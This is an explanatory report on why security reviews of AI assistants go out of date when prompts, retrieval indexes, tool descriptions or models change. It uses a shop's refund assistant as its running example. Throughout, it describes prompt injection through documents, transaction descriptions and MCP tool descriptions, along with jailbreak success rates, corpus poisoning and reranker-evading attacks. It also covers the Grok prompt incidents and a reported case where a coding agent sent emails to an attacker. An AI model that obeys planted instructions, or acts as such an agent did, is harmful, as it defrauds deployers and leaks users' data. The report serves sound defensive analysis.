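# Why security reviews of generative AI applications go out of date when prompts, retrieval indexes and models change

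## What a security review covers and what a generative AI application is made of

A security review examines an application and reports how well it withstands attack. It is a point-in-time review because it describes the application as it stood during the review. Applications built on generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content on request, tend to change soon afterwards. Their owners rewrite the model's instructions, new documents enter the store the application draws on for its answers, and the company that serves the model updates it. Each of these changes can alter what an attacker can do.

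An online shop, for example, might run a customer-support assistant that uses the shop's own documents to answer questions and can issue refunds of up to €100. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that builds and runs the application. The assistant uses a large language model that the shop does not own. A provider serves the model through an API, an interface that the shop's software calls over the internet.

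### One request, from complaint to refund

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the €60 back. The message first passes through a filter, which may be a list of rules or a smaller model that looks for abuse. The shop's software then searches its retrieval index, a store of passages from the returns policy, help pages, suppliers' manuals and notes on closed support cases, and picks the few that best match the complaint. It gives these passages to the model along with the customer's message, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that RAG lets an owner change a system's knowledge without retraining the model. The index changes often because this is convenient.

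Next the software assembles the text that goes to the model. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions on tone, refund conditions and subjects to avoid. It also includes tool definitions, each of which gives the name of a function the model can call, a plain-language description and the inputs the function needs. The shop has one tool that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. According to *Define tools*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any system prompt the deployer supplied. The description of the refund tool is therefore part of the text the model receives, along with the shop's instructions and some wording added by the provider.

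The model responds with a structured request to call the refund tool with an order number and an amount. It cannot move money itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits the request and that, for tools of this kind, the deployer's own code carries it out. Before issuing the refund, the shop can check that the order exists, that it belongs to this customer and that the amount is no more than €100. The result goes back to the model as further text, the model writes a reply, and another filter may check the reply before the customer reads it.

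| Part | In the support assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rules on tone and refunds | Deployer |
| User text | The complaint about the kettle | The customer, or an attacker posing as one |
| Retrieved passages | Policy, manuals, case notes | Deployer chooses what enters the index; suppliers and customers wrote some of it |
| Tool definitions | Order lookup, refund | Deployer, inside the provider's template |
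| Model | Reads the text, requests the refund | Provider |
| Filters | Checks on messages and replies | Deployer, provider or both |
| Settings | For example, how much randomness the model's output has | Deployer, within the provider's limits |
| Action | The payment, after a check in code | Deployer |

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides such services into five layers. The provider runs the first three, which are the supply of models, the infrastructure that runs them and the API. The application's developer runs the fourth, which assembles the text given to the model. The fifth is the output, including the answers and actions that result from it. When a shop commissions a review of its assistant, the most complicated component of the system therefore belongs to someone else.

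### One stream of text

The model receives the rows of the table as a single text. In the message format that OpenAI (2025) documented for its gpt-oss models, software renders the system message, the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, the user's text and the output of tools into one sequence of tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model processes and generates. Special tokens mark where each message begins and what role it has. If instructions conflict, the developer's rank above the user's, and tool output ranks last. The model applies this ranking only because it was trained to, and nothing outside the model enforces it. Similarly, according to OpenAI's guide, describing an output format in the prompt influences what the model writes, but a developer who needs a guarantee has to enforce the format separately during generation.

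Zhou and colleagues identify five trust boundaries in a model service, places where parties who distrust each other meet. One runs between the developer's instructions, the user's input and third-party content. They write that it is the only one of the five with no enforcement point in current models.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem that programmers have largely solved. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from ever interpreting the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they predict the next token from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody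 will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

Not every attack works. Developers can train a model to favour the deployer's instructions, mark retrieved passages as data, and filter out suspicious input. David C lists such measures as ways to make attacks harder. They still fail some of the time, and how often depends on the particular model and the text around the attack, so changing either can change the failure rate.

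Attackers exploit this mainly through prompt injection, which is text from a user or a document that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the deployer. In the direct form, the customer types the text into the chat. In the indirect form, somebody plants it in material that the application will later process. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it. At the shop, the text could arrive in a supplier's manual or in a complaint quoted in a case note. NIST separates the two forms by what the attacker needs, which is access to the chat for direct injection and control over an external resource for indirect injection. A test confined to the chat window therefore doesn't cover indirect injection.

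*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test in which the authors' security company, Blue41, found indirect injection in a working assistant at the bank Bunq. The assistant summarised customers' transactions, including the descriptions written by whoever sent each transfer. An attacker could send two cents with hostile text in the description and use the assistant for phishing. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but the route it describes is simple, and any application that retrieves text written by outsiders has a version of it.

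A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent, such as drafting a threatening letter. The term overlaps with prompt injection, and people confuse the two. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, reserve jailbreaking for violations of safety policy and prompt injection for cases where the model or application treats an attacker's content as instructions. An attacker may use prompt injection to jailbreak a model. The difference matters to the shop because its assistant is there to handle refunds, and paying one violates no general safety rule. A model that reliably refuses to write threats may still send €90 to somebody who never bought a kettle, and a provider's tests of refusals would not reveal this.

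The damage an injection can do depends on the tools the model can call. David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with fewer privileges than the model can trick it into using its own on their behalf. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every one of those tools, and to limit the model's actions with ordinary deterministic code. The €100 limit holds whatever the model writes if the shop's code enforces it, but if the limit appears only in the system prompt, an attacker can try to persuade the model to ignore it. Even with the limit in code, if the shop leaves the model to judge which refunds below €100 a customer deserves, an attacker can still ask for many small refunds.

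### Audit, penetration test and red-team exercise

Security reviews differ in what they examine and what they deliver. NIST's glossary defines an *audit* as an independent examination of records and activities against established controls, policies and procedures, with recommendations for change. At the shop, an auditor would read the refund policy, the list of employees who may edit the system prompt or add documents to the index, and the log of refunds paid. The auditor would then deliver a judgement on how far the shop meets the criteria.

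In a penetration test, as defined in NIST's entry *penetration testing*, assessors work under specific constraints and try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features. The shop's testers would try to extract other customers' data or obtain refunds they aren't owed. They then report the vulnerabilities they found, ideally with causes and remedies.

NIST's entry *red team exercise* defines the term as an exercise that simulates an adversary's attempt to compromise an organisation's mission or business processes, and that assesses the organisation as well as its systems. For example, the team might try to take €5,000 from the shop by any permitted means, and its report would cover whether anyone in the fraud department noticed.

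The term "red teaming" has become looser in AI. NIST's 2025 taxonomy uses it for any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies it to adversarial testing and jailbreaking in general. A "red-team report" on an AI product may thus contain the results of several thousand automated prompts and nothing about the staff, so readers have to check which kind of report it is.

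All of these reviews produce findings, including findings that an attack failed. Those warrant some suspicion even on the day of the test. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) points out that testing often has a narrow scope because resources, especially time, are limited, while malicious attackers can take as long as they need. Testing is also less likely than examining documents to uncover weaknesses in policy and configuration, so the guide recommends combining the two. Combining them also helps when the application changes after the review. An auditor's description of how the shop approves edits to its prompt can remain accurate after the prompt has changed, whereas a tester's list of failed attacks relates to the old wording.

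### Attack success rate

With a language model, the same attack may fail on one try and succeed on the next. Testers therefore often report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal, under a stated set of attacks and a stated judge. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, slightly simplified,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i),$$

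where $P_i$ is the attacker's $i$-th goal, $R_i$ is the system's response to the attack that pursues it, and $J$ is the judge, a person or a program that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The formula doesn't specify what counts as one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 0.89 and a rival 0.31. The higher score was based on the most promising of 392 responses per goal, and the lower on a single response. An attack that works once in a hundred tries will work at least once in 392 tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$, so a large part of such a gap can come from the difference in the number of tries. They then sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each at a higher randomness setting. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response counted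 as a success. An earlier study with a different judge had reported 31 per cent on a single try.

By the same arithmetic, a few failed attempts prove little. Suppose an injection against the refund tool works one time in a hundred. A tester who tries it 20 times has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time. A fraudster who runs a script over a weekend can make enough attempts to find one that works.

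Judges also make errors, and these can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each. The judge reports a success rate of 60 per cent for the first system and 46 per cent for the second, because its errors are more often false alarms for the first and missed successes for the second. A new model version that phrases its refusals differently could produce a similar gap with no change in security, which makes it harder to compare an application before and after an update.

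### What a result holds for

A test result holds for a configuration $c$, a set of attacks $A$ and a period of testing. The configuration is everything that fixes the application's behaviour at a given moment:

$$c = (\text{model}, \text{prompt}, \text{index}, \text{tools}, \text{filters}, \text{settings})$$

Chouldechova and colleagues write the system under test as $L(P; \phi)$, where $\phi$ stands for the system prompt, the randomness of the output and other parameters. The tuple extends that idea to the whole application. It is still a simplification because it leaves out stored memories, monitoring and human operators, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count as parts of a language model system. A careful reviewer would record those as well.

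Changing any element produces a configuration that nobody has tested. If the shop adds a sentence asking the assistant to be generous with loyal customers, an employee uploads a new manual, or the provider moves to a newer model, the old attack success rate belongs to a different $c$. The tuple includes the settings because they can also affect an attacker's chance of success. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of Llama 2's output, the success rate on a single try stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest values, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness. A deployer who increases randomness to make replies sound livelier may therefore help an attacker who tries repeatedly.

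A review needs to state which attacks it covered because the set of known attacks keeps growing. NIST observes that evaluations capture a model's vulnerability "at a particular moment in time" and that assessments may change when new attacks appear, so a result can go out of date even if the application doesn't change. The dates also matter because the shop can save a copy of its prompt and its index, but not of the provider's model. The date of the test may be the best available record of which model was tested.

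If the shop loads new documents every night, a five-day penetration test runs against several configurations unless someone freezes the index. Ninety days later, the assistant has had about ninety configurations. Conventional software also changes between reviews, but it seldom has a component that someone else can replace overnight.

An untested configuration is not necessarily insecure. The edit may leave the attack success rate unchanged or lower it. If the shop removes the refund tool, nobody can talk the assistant into paying a refund, even though no tester has seen the new configuration. Some findings can also be shown to hold without retesting. As long as the code that checks the €100 limit stays the same and every refund passes through it, rewriting the system prompt cannot raise the limit. Findings that depend on the model's own behaviour cannot be confirmed this way. The old result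 is then evidence about a similar application, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much that kind of change usually moves the success rate.

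## How prompt edits change resistance to attack

The shop can edit its system prompt in a minute, usually for reasons unrelated to security, such as giving the assistant a warmer tone or stopping it from telling customers to read the returns policy. These edits can still change which attacks succeed, because every reply depends on the whole prompt.

A language model produces its reply one token at a time. If $s$ is the system prompt, $x$ the rest of the input and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the reply, then the probability of that reply is

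$$P(y \mid s, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid s, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The prompt $s$ appears in every factor. The model generates refusals and requests to call the refund tool in the same way as any other reply, so changing one line of $s$ can make either more or less likely. In conventional software, a programmer who rewords an error message can check in the code that the payment routine never uses it. Nobody can similarly confirm that a sentence about tone in the prompt affects only tone. For most inputs the effect will be too small to notice, but it matters for inputs where the model was already close to responding differently, which are the ones attackers look for.

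### A friendlier support assistant

Suppose the shop's prompt says: "Issue a refund only if the order record shows delivery and the customer has described the fault. If anything is unclear, ask for a photo." Customers complain that the assistant asks too many questions, so an employee leaves the wording of the refund rule unchanged but adds: "Be warm. Match the customer's tone, and don't make people repeat or justify what they have already told us."

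The edit works as intended for the customer with the broken kettle and saves a question. Then a fraudster writes an indignant message claiming that he sent the photo last week. The model still has an instruction to ask for a photo, but it now also has one not to make him repeat himself. It may still ask, but the share of such messages that end in a refund could easily rise, and the employee who made the edit wasn't thinking about fraud. The new line could also lead the model to give more weight to a retrieved case note that says the customer has already supplied proof.

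Suppose the edit raises the fraudster's success rate from 1 in 100, as in the earlier example, to 3 in 100. The chance that 20 attempts all fail would drop from 82 per cent to 54 per cent, so 20 failures in a row would be likely with either prompt. The fraudster would now need about 33 attempts per refund on average instead of 100, though the €100 limit in the shop's code would still apply.

An edit can also make the shop's assistant more resistant to attack. A line telling the assistant to hand doubtful cases to a colleague would probably lower the attack success rate, even if whoever wrote it was thinking only of customer satisfaction.

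### What happened to Grok

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has published accounts of two prompt changes that went wrong in 2025. Grok answers posts on the social network X, so the results were public.

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorisation. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat quoted in full, the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on one political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on almost any topic, including VentureBeat's example of a question about why enterprise software is hard to replace.

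xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process for prompts. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. It did not explain how it had noticed the problem, though users and journalists had been sharing screenshots of the replies.

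The July incident resembles the shop's edit more closely. In an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update to upstream code at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly added deprecated instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprovoked. Staff noticed the next morning, and xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

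To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and observing what changed. It blamed three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending the politically correct. Another told it to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply, and the third asked for engaging replies that sounded human. According to xAI's statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the instruction to follow tone and context led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, however unsavoury, when it should have refused. A shop could easily give its own assistant the lines about tone and engagement.

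xAI's explanation is plausible, but it came without figures from the ablations, and the company had also edited the prompt on purpose a few days earlier. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI told Grok in its public instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The antisemitic posts followed both changes, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

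xAI updated its published prompts by hand, and Willison found that the line about political correctness was missing from their history. A reviewer who took the prompt from GitHub would have tested a different prompt from the one in the live system.

In mid-July xAI responded to further problems by editing the prompts again. In a new line quoted by Willison, xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. In another line, xAI told Grok to distrust third-party web sources about its own identity, and later added a few words to that line. Each edit created another configuration, and it was again uncertain what else the change might affect.

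### One model under a hundred prompts

xAI's accounts give no attack success rates. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, measured them for one model under 100 different system prompts, as part of a project on predicting a system's success rate from a few probes.

Helm and colleagues chose gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, because its success rate was closest to the median of 79 models they had tested. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the 100 prompts in six categories meant to resemble real deployments. Some prompts gave explicit safety guidelines, while others set a tone of voice, a persona, an output format or a subject area. Helm and colleagues then ran the same 2,622 attack prompts against every version. The attack prompts were the final messages of longer conversations in the MultiBreak benchmark,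 sent without the earlier messages.

On the same model, the attack success rate ranged from 0.221 (about 580 successful attacks) under the most resistant prompt to 0.796 (about 2,090) under the least resistant. With this many attempts, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap.

The way replies were judged may explain some of this. Helm and colleagues mainly used a list of 30 refusal phrases, counting a reply as a success for the attacker if it contained none of them and was at least ten characters long. A model that declined in unusual words would count as jailbroken, and prompts that set a persona or a tone are likely to produce unusual words. GPT-4o-mini also judged a sample of replies from the 79 models. It was stricter overall but ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Those models had no system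 prompts, however, so the comparison doesn't settle how well a list of phrases detects refusals in a hundred different styles. The attack set also contains a category of harmless requests, and answering one of those counts as a success for the attacker too.

Ordinary edits are unlikely to cause swings this large. o3-mini wrote the 100 prompts to differ from one another, and the range compares the two extremes. No two of them are the same prompt before and after a one-sentence change. Larger models may also respond less strongly to their instructions. And since the attacks were jailbreaks against a model without tools, the shop can learn little from them about refunds. Still, a jailbreak rate measured under one system prompt is a poor guide to how the same model will behave under a very different one.

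Helm and colleagues also tested a much smaller addition as a defence, on a range of models. They placed one example of a refused attack before each user message, choosing for each model the example that blocked the most attacks. The models then refused more harmless requests as well. The share of 100 harmless requests that they answered fell from 73 to 41 per cent according to the phrase list, and from 68 to 47 per cent according to GPT-4o-mini. In a check on fresh attacks, the attack success rate fell by about as much as the share of harmless requests answered. If the shop's prompt included such an example, customers would complain about needless refusals, and an employee who deleted it to please them would be removing a defence.

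### A prompt that changes every day

A prompt can also change without anybody editing it. Many open models come with a chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the single text the model receives, and many of these templates insert the current date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested the effect of the date on six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They turned off randomness in the output and changed only the date. Rerunning a test with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference in answers between two dates came from the date.

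On ordinary benchmark questions, switching between two dates in 2024–2026 changed a median of 6.6 per cent of answers from right to wrong or wrong to right. Moving the date by a single day changed 4.3 per cent. Most of the changes cancelled out, so overall scores shifted by only about two percentage points, and a team that watched only the average score would have missed them.

For attacks, Zahran and colleagues started from 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked against Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, with the date set to 26 April 2026. All 786 worked again with that date. With nine other plausible dates, between 68 and 85 per cent still worked. The results varied with the method that had generated the attack:

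| Attack family | Attacks that worked on 26 April | Share still working, across nine plausible dates |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 375 | 81–93% |
| GCG | 147 | 65–76% |
| GPTFuzzer | 122 | 43–92% |
| DeepInception | 74 | 58–93% |
| CodeChameleon | 64 | 52–72% |

The set also included four attacks from a sixth family, too few to say much about. A tester who replayed the DeepInception attacks would have found nearly all of them working on one date and little more than half on another, while results for ReNeLLM would have varied much less between dates.

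These are shares of attacks already known to work, not attack success rates. Zahran and colleagues selected attacks that had succeeded on 26 April, so testing them on another date could only lower the share. The figures leave out attacks that failed that day, some of which might succeed on another. Those attacks matter more for a security review because reviewers report failed attacks as reassurance.

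Just over half of the 786 attacks failed on at least one of eight randomly chosen dates, but only 2.5 per cent failed on all eight. The effect does not seem specific to dates. In a pilot with 32 of the attacks, processing requests in batches of four instead of one at a time changed the outcome of nine. Many of these attacks only just work, and almost any small change seems able to stop some of them.

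Responses to plain requests were steadier. Zahran and colleagues gave all six models 100 harmless questions that sound dangerous, to measure over-refusal, the tendency to refuse safe requests. No plausible date changed any model's over-refusal significantly. The four models that don't write out their reasoning first still answered 97 to 100 per cent of the questions they had answered at the baseline date. Refusals of 100 unsafe requests didn't change significantly either. Samples of 100 could miss a small effect, but there is no sign that changing the date makes a model generally stricter or more lenient.

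The date can also affect detectors. Zahran and colleagues trained small classifiers to flag harmful prompts from the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B. With the date used for training, the classifiers missed 2.4 per cent of harmful prompts. With the plausible dates that changed the model's output most, the same classifiers missed 3.7 to 4.4 per cent at the same thresholds.

Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date during an evaluation and reporting it with the results. The shop can do that for a test but not for the live assistant, which needs today's date to work out whether a return is within 30 days. Deployers of Granite and Mistral, two of the tested models, can avoid a date they didn't ask for by supplying their own system message, because the templates put the date in the default one. If a provider applies the template on its own servers, the deployer may never learn which date,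 if any, was inserted.

### Tool descriptions from outside servers

The deployer doesn't always write the tool descriptions that reach the model. Many applications connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A company that offers tools runs an MCP server, which sends a description of each tool to the application, and the application passes it on to the model. The shop might connect a parcel carrier's tracking tool this way.

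Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes how a malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description, because the model receives the full description while users typically see a simplified version. Some applications ask the user to approve a tool on installation, but the server can replace the description afterwards, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull".

The new description can also change how the model uses tools from other servers. Invariant Labs connected Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained instructions about email. Cursor's agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The attack worked without the agent calling the adding tool. Invariant Labs sells protection against such attacks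 and prepared this one itself, but one would expect this result when all descriptions reach the model in the same stream of text.

A sentence in the carrier's tracking tool could influence the shop's refunds, even if the carrier means no harm. If the carrier adds a remark that a parcel without a scan for five days is probably lost, the assistant may start refunding parcels that are merely late. This can happen when nobody at the shop has edited anything and the refund tool's description hasn't changed.

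The official specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), requires applications to treat a server's notes on how its tools behave (tool annotations) as untrusted unless the server is trusted. That rule helps with servers the shop never trusted, but not if a trusted server changes hands or an attacker breaks into it.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the published versions of servers in the public MCP registry. The registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, of which 8,900 had more than one version. Of these, 51.1 per cent had changed what they advertise, and 40.6 per cent had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. For 370 servers, or 4.2 per cent, another host had replaced the original behind the same name, though some of these moves may just reflect a new hosting company. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a deployer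 cannot use it to find out whether the text its model receives has changed.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the registry for 89 days and found a slower pace of change. Only 11.9 per cent of entries changed within 30 days, and 3.3 per cent changed their description. Among servers with enough observations, three-quarters never changed, while the most active 5 per cent produced 61 per cent of all changes. These figures are compatible with Kraishan's because Kraishan looked only at servers with several versions, over a period of up to a year. The descriptions Bharti tracked are registry blurbs of at most 100 characters, and neither study followed changes in the tool descriptions that models receive.

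Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the application stores a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of each approved tool description and checks it before using the tool. This detects a changed description, but not a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) describes sending identical queries repeatedly to 16 MCP servers over 77 days. The responses of seven tools drifted, although every recorded server version stayed the same. One of the seven reports current conditions, so its responses should change, and drift alone does not prove an attack. In a separate test with tools swapped after approval, an identity check cut corrupted calls from 93 of 1,476 (6.3 per cent) to 20 of 1,159 (1.7 per cent).

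## How a changing retrieval index lets in new attacks and exposes new data

The shop might edit its system prompt once a month, but its retrieval index changes whenever a supplier revises a manual or an employee closes a support case. A new document can contain text written by an attacker. Even a harmless document can make the model more likely to answer questions it should refuse. And if the index holds outdated access rights, the assistant may show a document to somebody who shouldn't see it.

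### How a document reaches the model

If the shop had first indexed only its own policy and help pages and added the case notes later, a reviewer who tested the assistant before then would have had no reason to try an attack through a customer's complaint.

Next, a program splits each document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred tokens. Where it cuts matters because a rule may land in one chunk and its exception in the next. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes tests on Indian government regulations. With 256-token chunks that overlapped by 32 tokens, recall of the needed evidence in the top five chunks was about 0.90, compared with 0.87 without overlap.

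An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the customer's question. In the notation of Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, the score of passage $T_i$ for question $Q$ is

$$S(Q, T_i) = \text{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i)),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ compute the vectors and $\text{Sim}$ measures their similarity, commonly as the cosine of the angle between them. A new embedding model changes every score even if all documents stay the same. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) reports little overlap between the ten passages that different embedding models ranked highest for the same question.

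Retrieval accuracy also depends on how the embedding model and the chunking method work together. In *Comparing Chunking and Embedding Strategies for Turkish RAG Systems* (2026), four modern embedding models came within 1.33 percentage points of one another in accuracy when the chunks followed the layout of the documents. With two methods that ignored layout, the models differed by more than seven points, and a different model was most accurate with each method. A deployer who changes both the embedding model and the chunking method at once therefore can't predict the result from earlier tests of either.

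The program stores each vector with its text and notes such as its date and who may read it. Rebuilding the whole index takes a lot of computing, so production systems usually update one document at a time. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the safe procedure is to delete all chunks of the old version before inserting the new ones. If a deletion misses a chunk, the assistant may keep quoting last year's returns policy. New chunks can also take seconds to minutes to become searchable in a database spread over several machines. The guide recommends storing a version and a timestamp with every chunk, which makes it possible to find out later which text the model received.

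When a question arrives, the retriever picks the $k$ passages with the highest scores. Leaving ties aside, passage $T_i$ is among them if fewer than $k$ other passages score higher:

$$\left|\{\, j : S(Q, T_j) > S(Q, T_i) \,\}\right| < k.$$

Many systems first fetch a longer list of passages, then use a reranker to select the final few. A reranker is a second, slower model that processes the question and a passage together, whereas the retriever only compares their vectors. The search should also leave out passages the user isn't allowed to read.

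### A supplier's FAQ displaces a rule

Suppose the shop's retriever passes three passages to the model, and a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived broken. Overnight, the shop has added a supplier's FAQ. The scores are invented:

| Passage | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's FAQ: what to do if your kettle arrives broken | 0.88 | – | 1 |
| Returns policy: refunds for damaged goods | 0.82 | 1 | 2 |
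| Kettle manual: warranty | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| Returns policy: report damage within 14 days | 0.74 | 3 | 4 |

The model no longer receives the 14-day rule, so a customer who reports the damage after six weeks may now get a refund. Nobody attacked the shop, and an employee who searched the index for the rule would still find it.

A new passage enters the top $k$ only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring passage already there, which scored 0.74. A toaster manual would probably score lower and leave the answer about kettles unchanged. Most additions therefore don't affect most questions, at least in a vector search with a fixed embedding model. BM25, a common keyword method, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so any addition can slightly shift the scores of existing passages.

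An attacker writes a document to suit the question. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily such documents are retrieved, using 623 questions from two public test collections, SciFact and NFCorpus. On SciFact, a retriever that combined keywords and vectors put a planted document in the top ten for every question, even with only one planted document per question. On NFCorpus, it did so for 88.9 per cent of questions.

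Displacing the genuine evidence took more documents. On SciFact, the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten results was 66.3 per cent in the clean collection. It fell to 64.7 per cent with one planted document, 59.3 with three and 54.7 with five, although five documents made up only 0.10 per cent of the collection.

These attackers knew the exact question, which a fraudster usually won't. But on longer SciFact questions, when five planted documents were based on only two random words from the question, at least one still reached the top ten 39.5 per cent of the time. With four words, this rose to 89.5 per cent. Sung and colleagues measured only retrieval, so the model might still not use a planted document, or might rely on the genuine one next to it.

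### Poisoning with false documents

Corpus poisoning means inserting documents into an index to manipulate answers, and the planted text doesn't need to contain instructions. Lu and colleagues distinguish poisoning with false statements from prompt injection because it gives the model false information rather than commands. At the shop, a complaint copied into a case note could falsely mention that the returns period is now twelve months, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would not detect it.

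*PoisonedRAG* (2024) made this kind of attack well known. When the database held five malicious texts per target question among 2,681,468 clean ones, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97 per cent of those questions. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a 90 per cent success rate for the attack on standard question sets.

The attack succeeds much less often against a system with a reranker. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) reran older attacks on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with and without a reranker. They had trained the rerankers only on ordinary documents from the same field, not on attacks. With the MiniLM reranker, the success rate of one version of PoisonedRAG fell from 72.6 to 34.8 per cent, and that of a later attack, CorruptRAG-AS, fell from 85.8 to 3.0 per cent. Accuracy on clean documents rose from 33.4 to 37.4 per cent.

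Yang and colleagues then designed an attack for systems with rerankers, and it was effective again even with a single planted document. The 3 per cent figure therefore applies only to MiniLM against an attack designed for systems without a reranker. If the shop removed the reranker to speed up its replies, an attack that had almost always failed in the review could succeed most of the time. The engineer who removed it might think of the reranker only as a tool for better search results.

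Lu and colleagues also planted only one document per question, and their attacks succeeded 61 to 91 per cent of the time against four small open models, but their collections were tiny. The best results, 86 to 91 per cent, came from an index with fewer than 130 clean passages, and the worst, 61 to 63 per cent, from one with 9,139. A planted document competes with fewer passages in a small index, which may explain the difference, but the questions also differed.

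Defences against poisoning tend to look better in their first tests than later. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) surveys 47 studies of defences against poisoning, prompt injection and documents of doubtful origin. In 45 per cent of the studies, the documented ways the defence fails include an adaptive attack. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence that an attacker can defeat just by reading its specification.

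A defence can also cause wrong answers. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared responses to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. Some defences stopped attacks on certain questions but led the model to give the attacker's answer on others. An average success rate doesn't show this. The defences also ranked differently depending on how success was defined.

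Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can write to the index. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, object that this is often unrealistic for private or curated collections. They are right about an index that contains only the shop's own policies, but once case notes are added, anyone who can submit a complaint can write to it.

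Controlling who can add documents would therefore prevent many attacks, but researchers have rarely studied it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 135 studies by the point at which an attack or defence acts. They found 42 on attacks that plant content before retrieval, but only four on defences that protect the knowledge base itself, for example by checking where documents come from.

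### Harmless documents and weaker refusals

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether models answer more safely when given retrieved text, as a deployer who trusts every document in the index might expect. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models. For each question, BM25 retrieved the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and the model answered with or without them. Llama Guard 2 then classified each response as safe or unsafe.

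Eight of the 11 models gave a much larger share of unsafe responses with retrieval than without it. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent. That model gave unsafe responses in seven of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

The obvious suspect is Wikipedia, which describes some dangerous things in detail. An and colleagues therefore had two models check the paragraphs, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged the same paragraph in it. Only 5.3 per cent of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe responses for six of the 11 models, in per cent:

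| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
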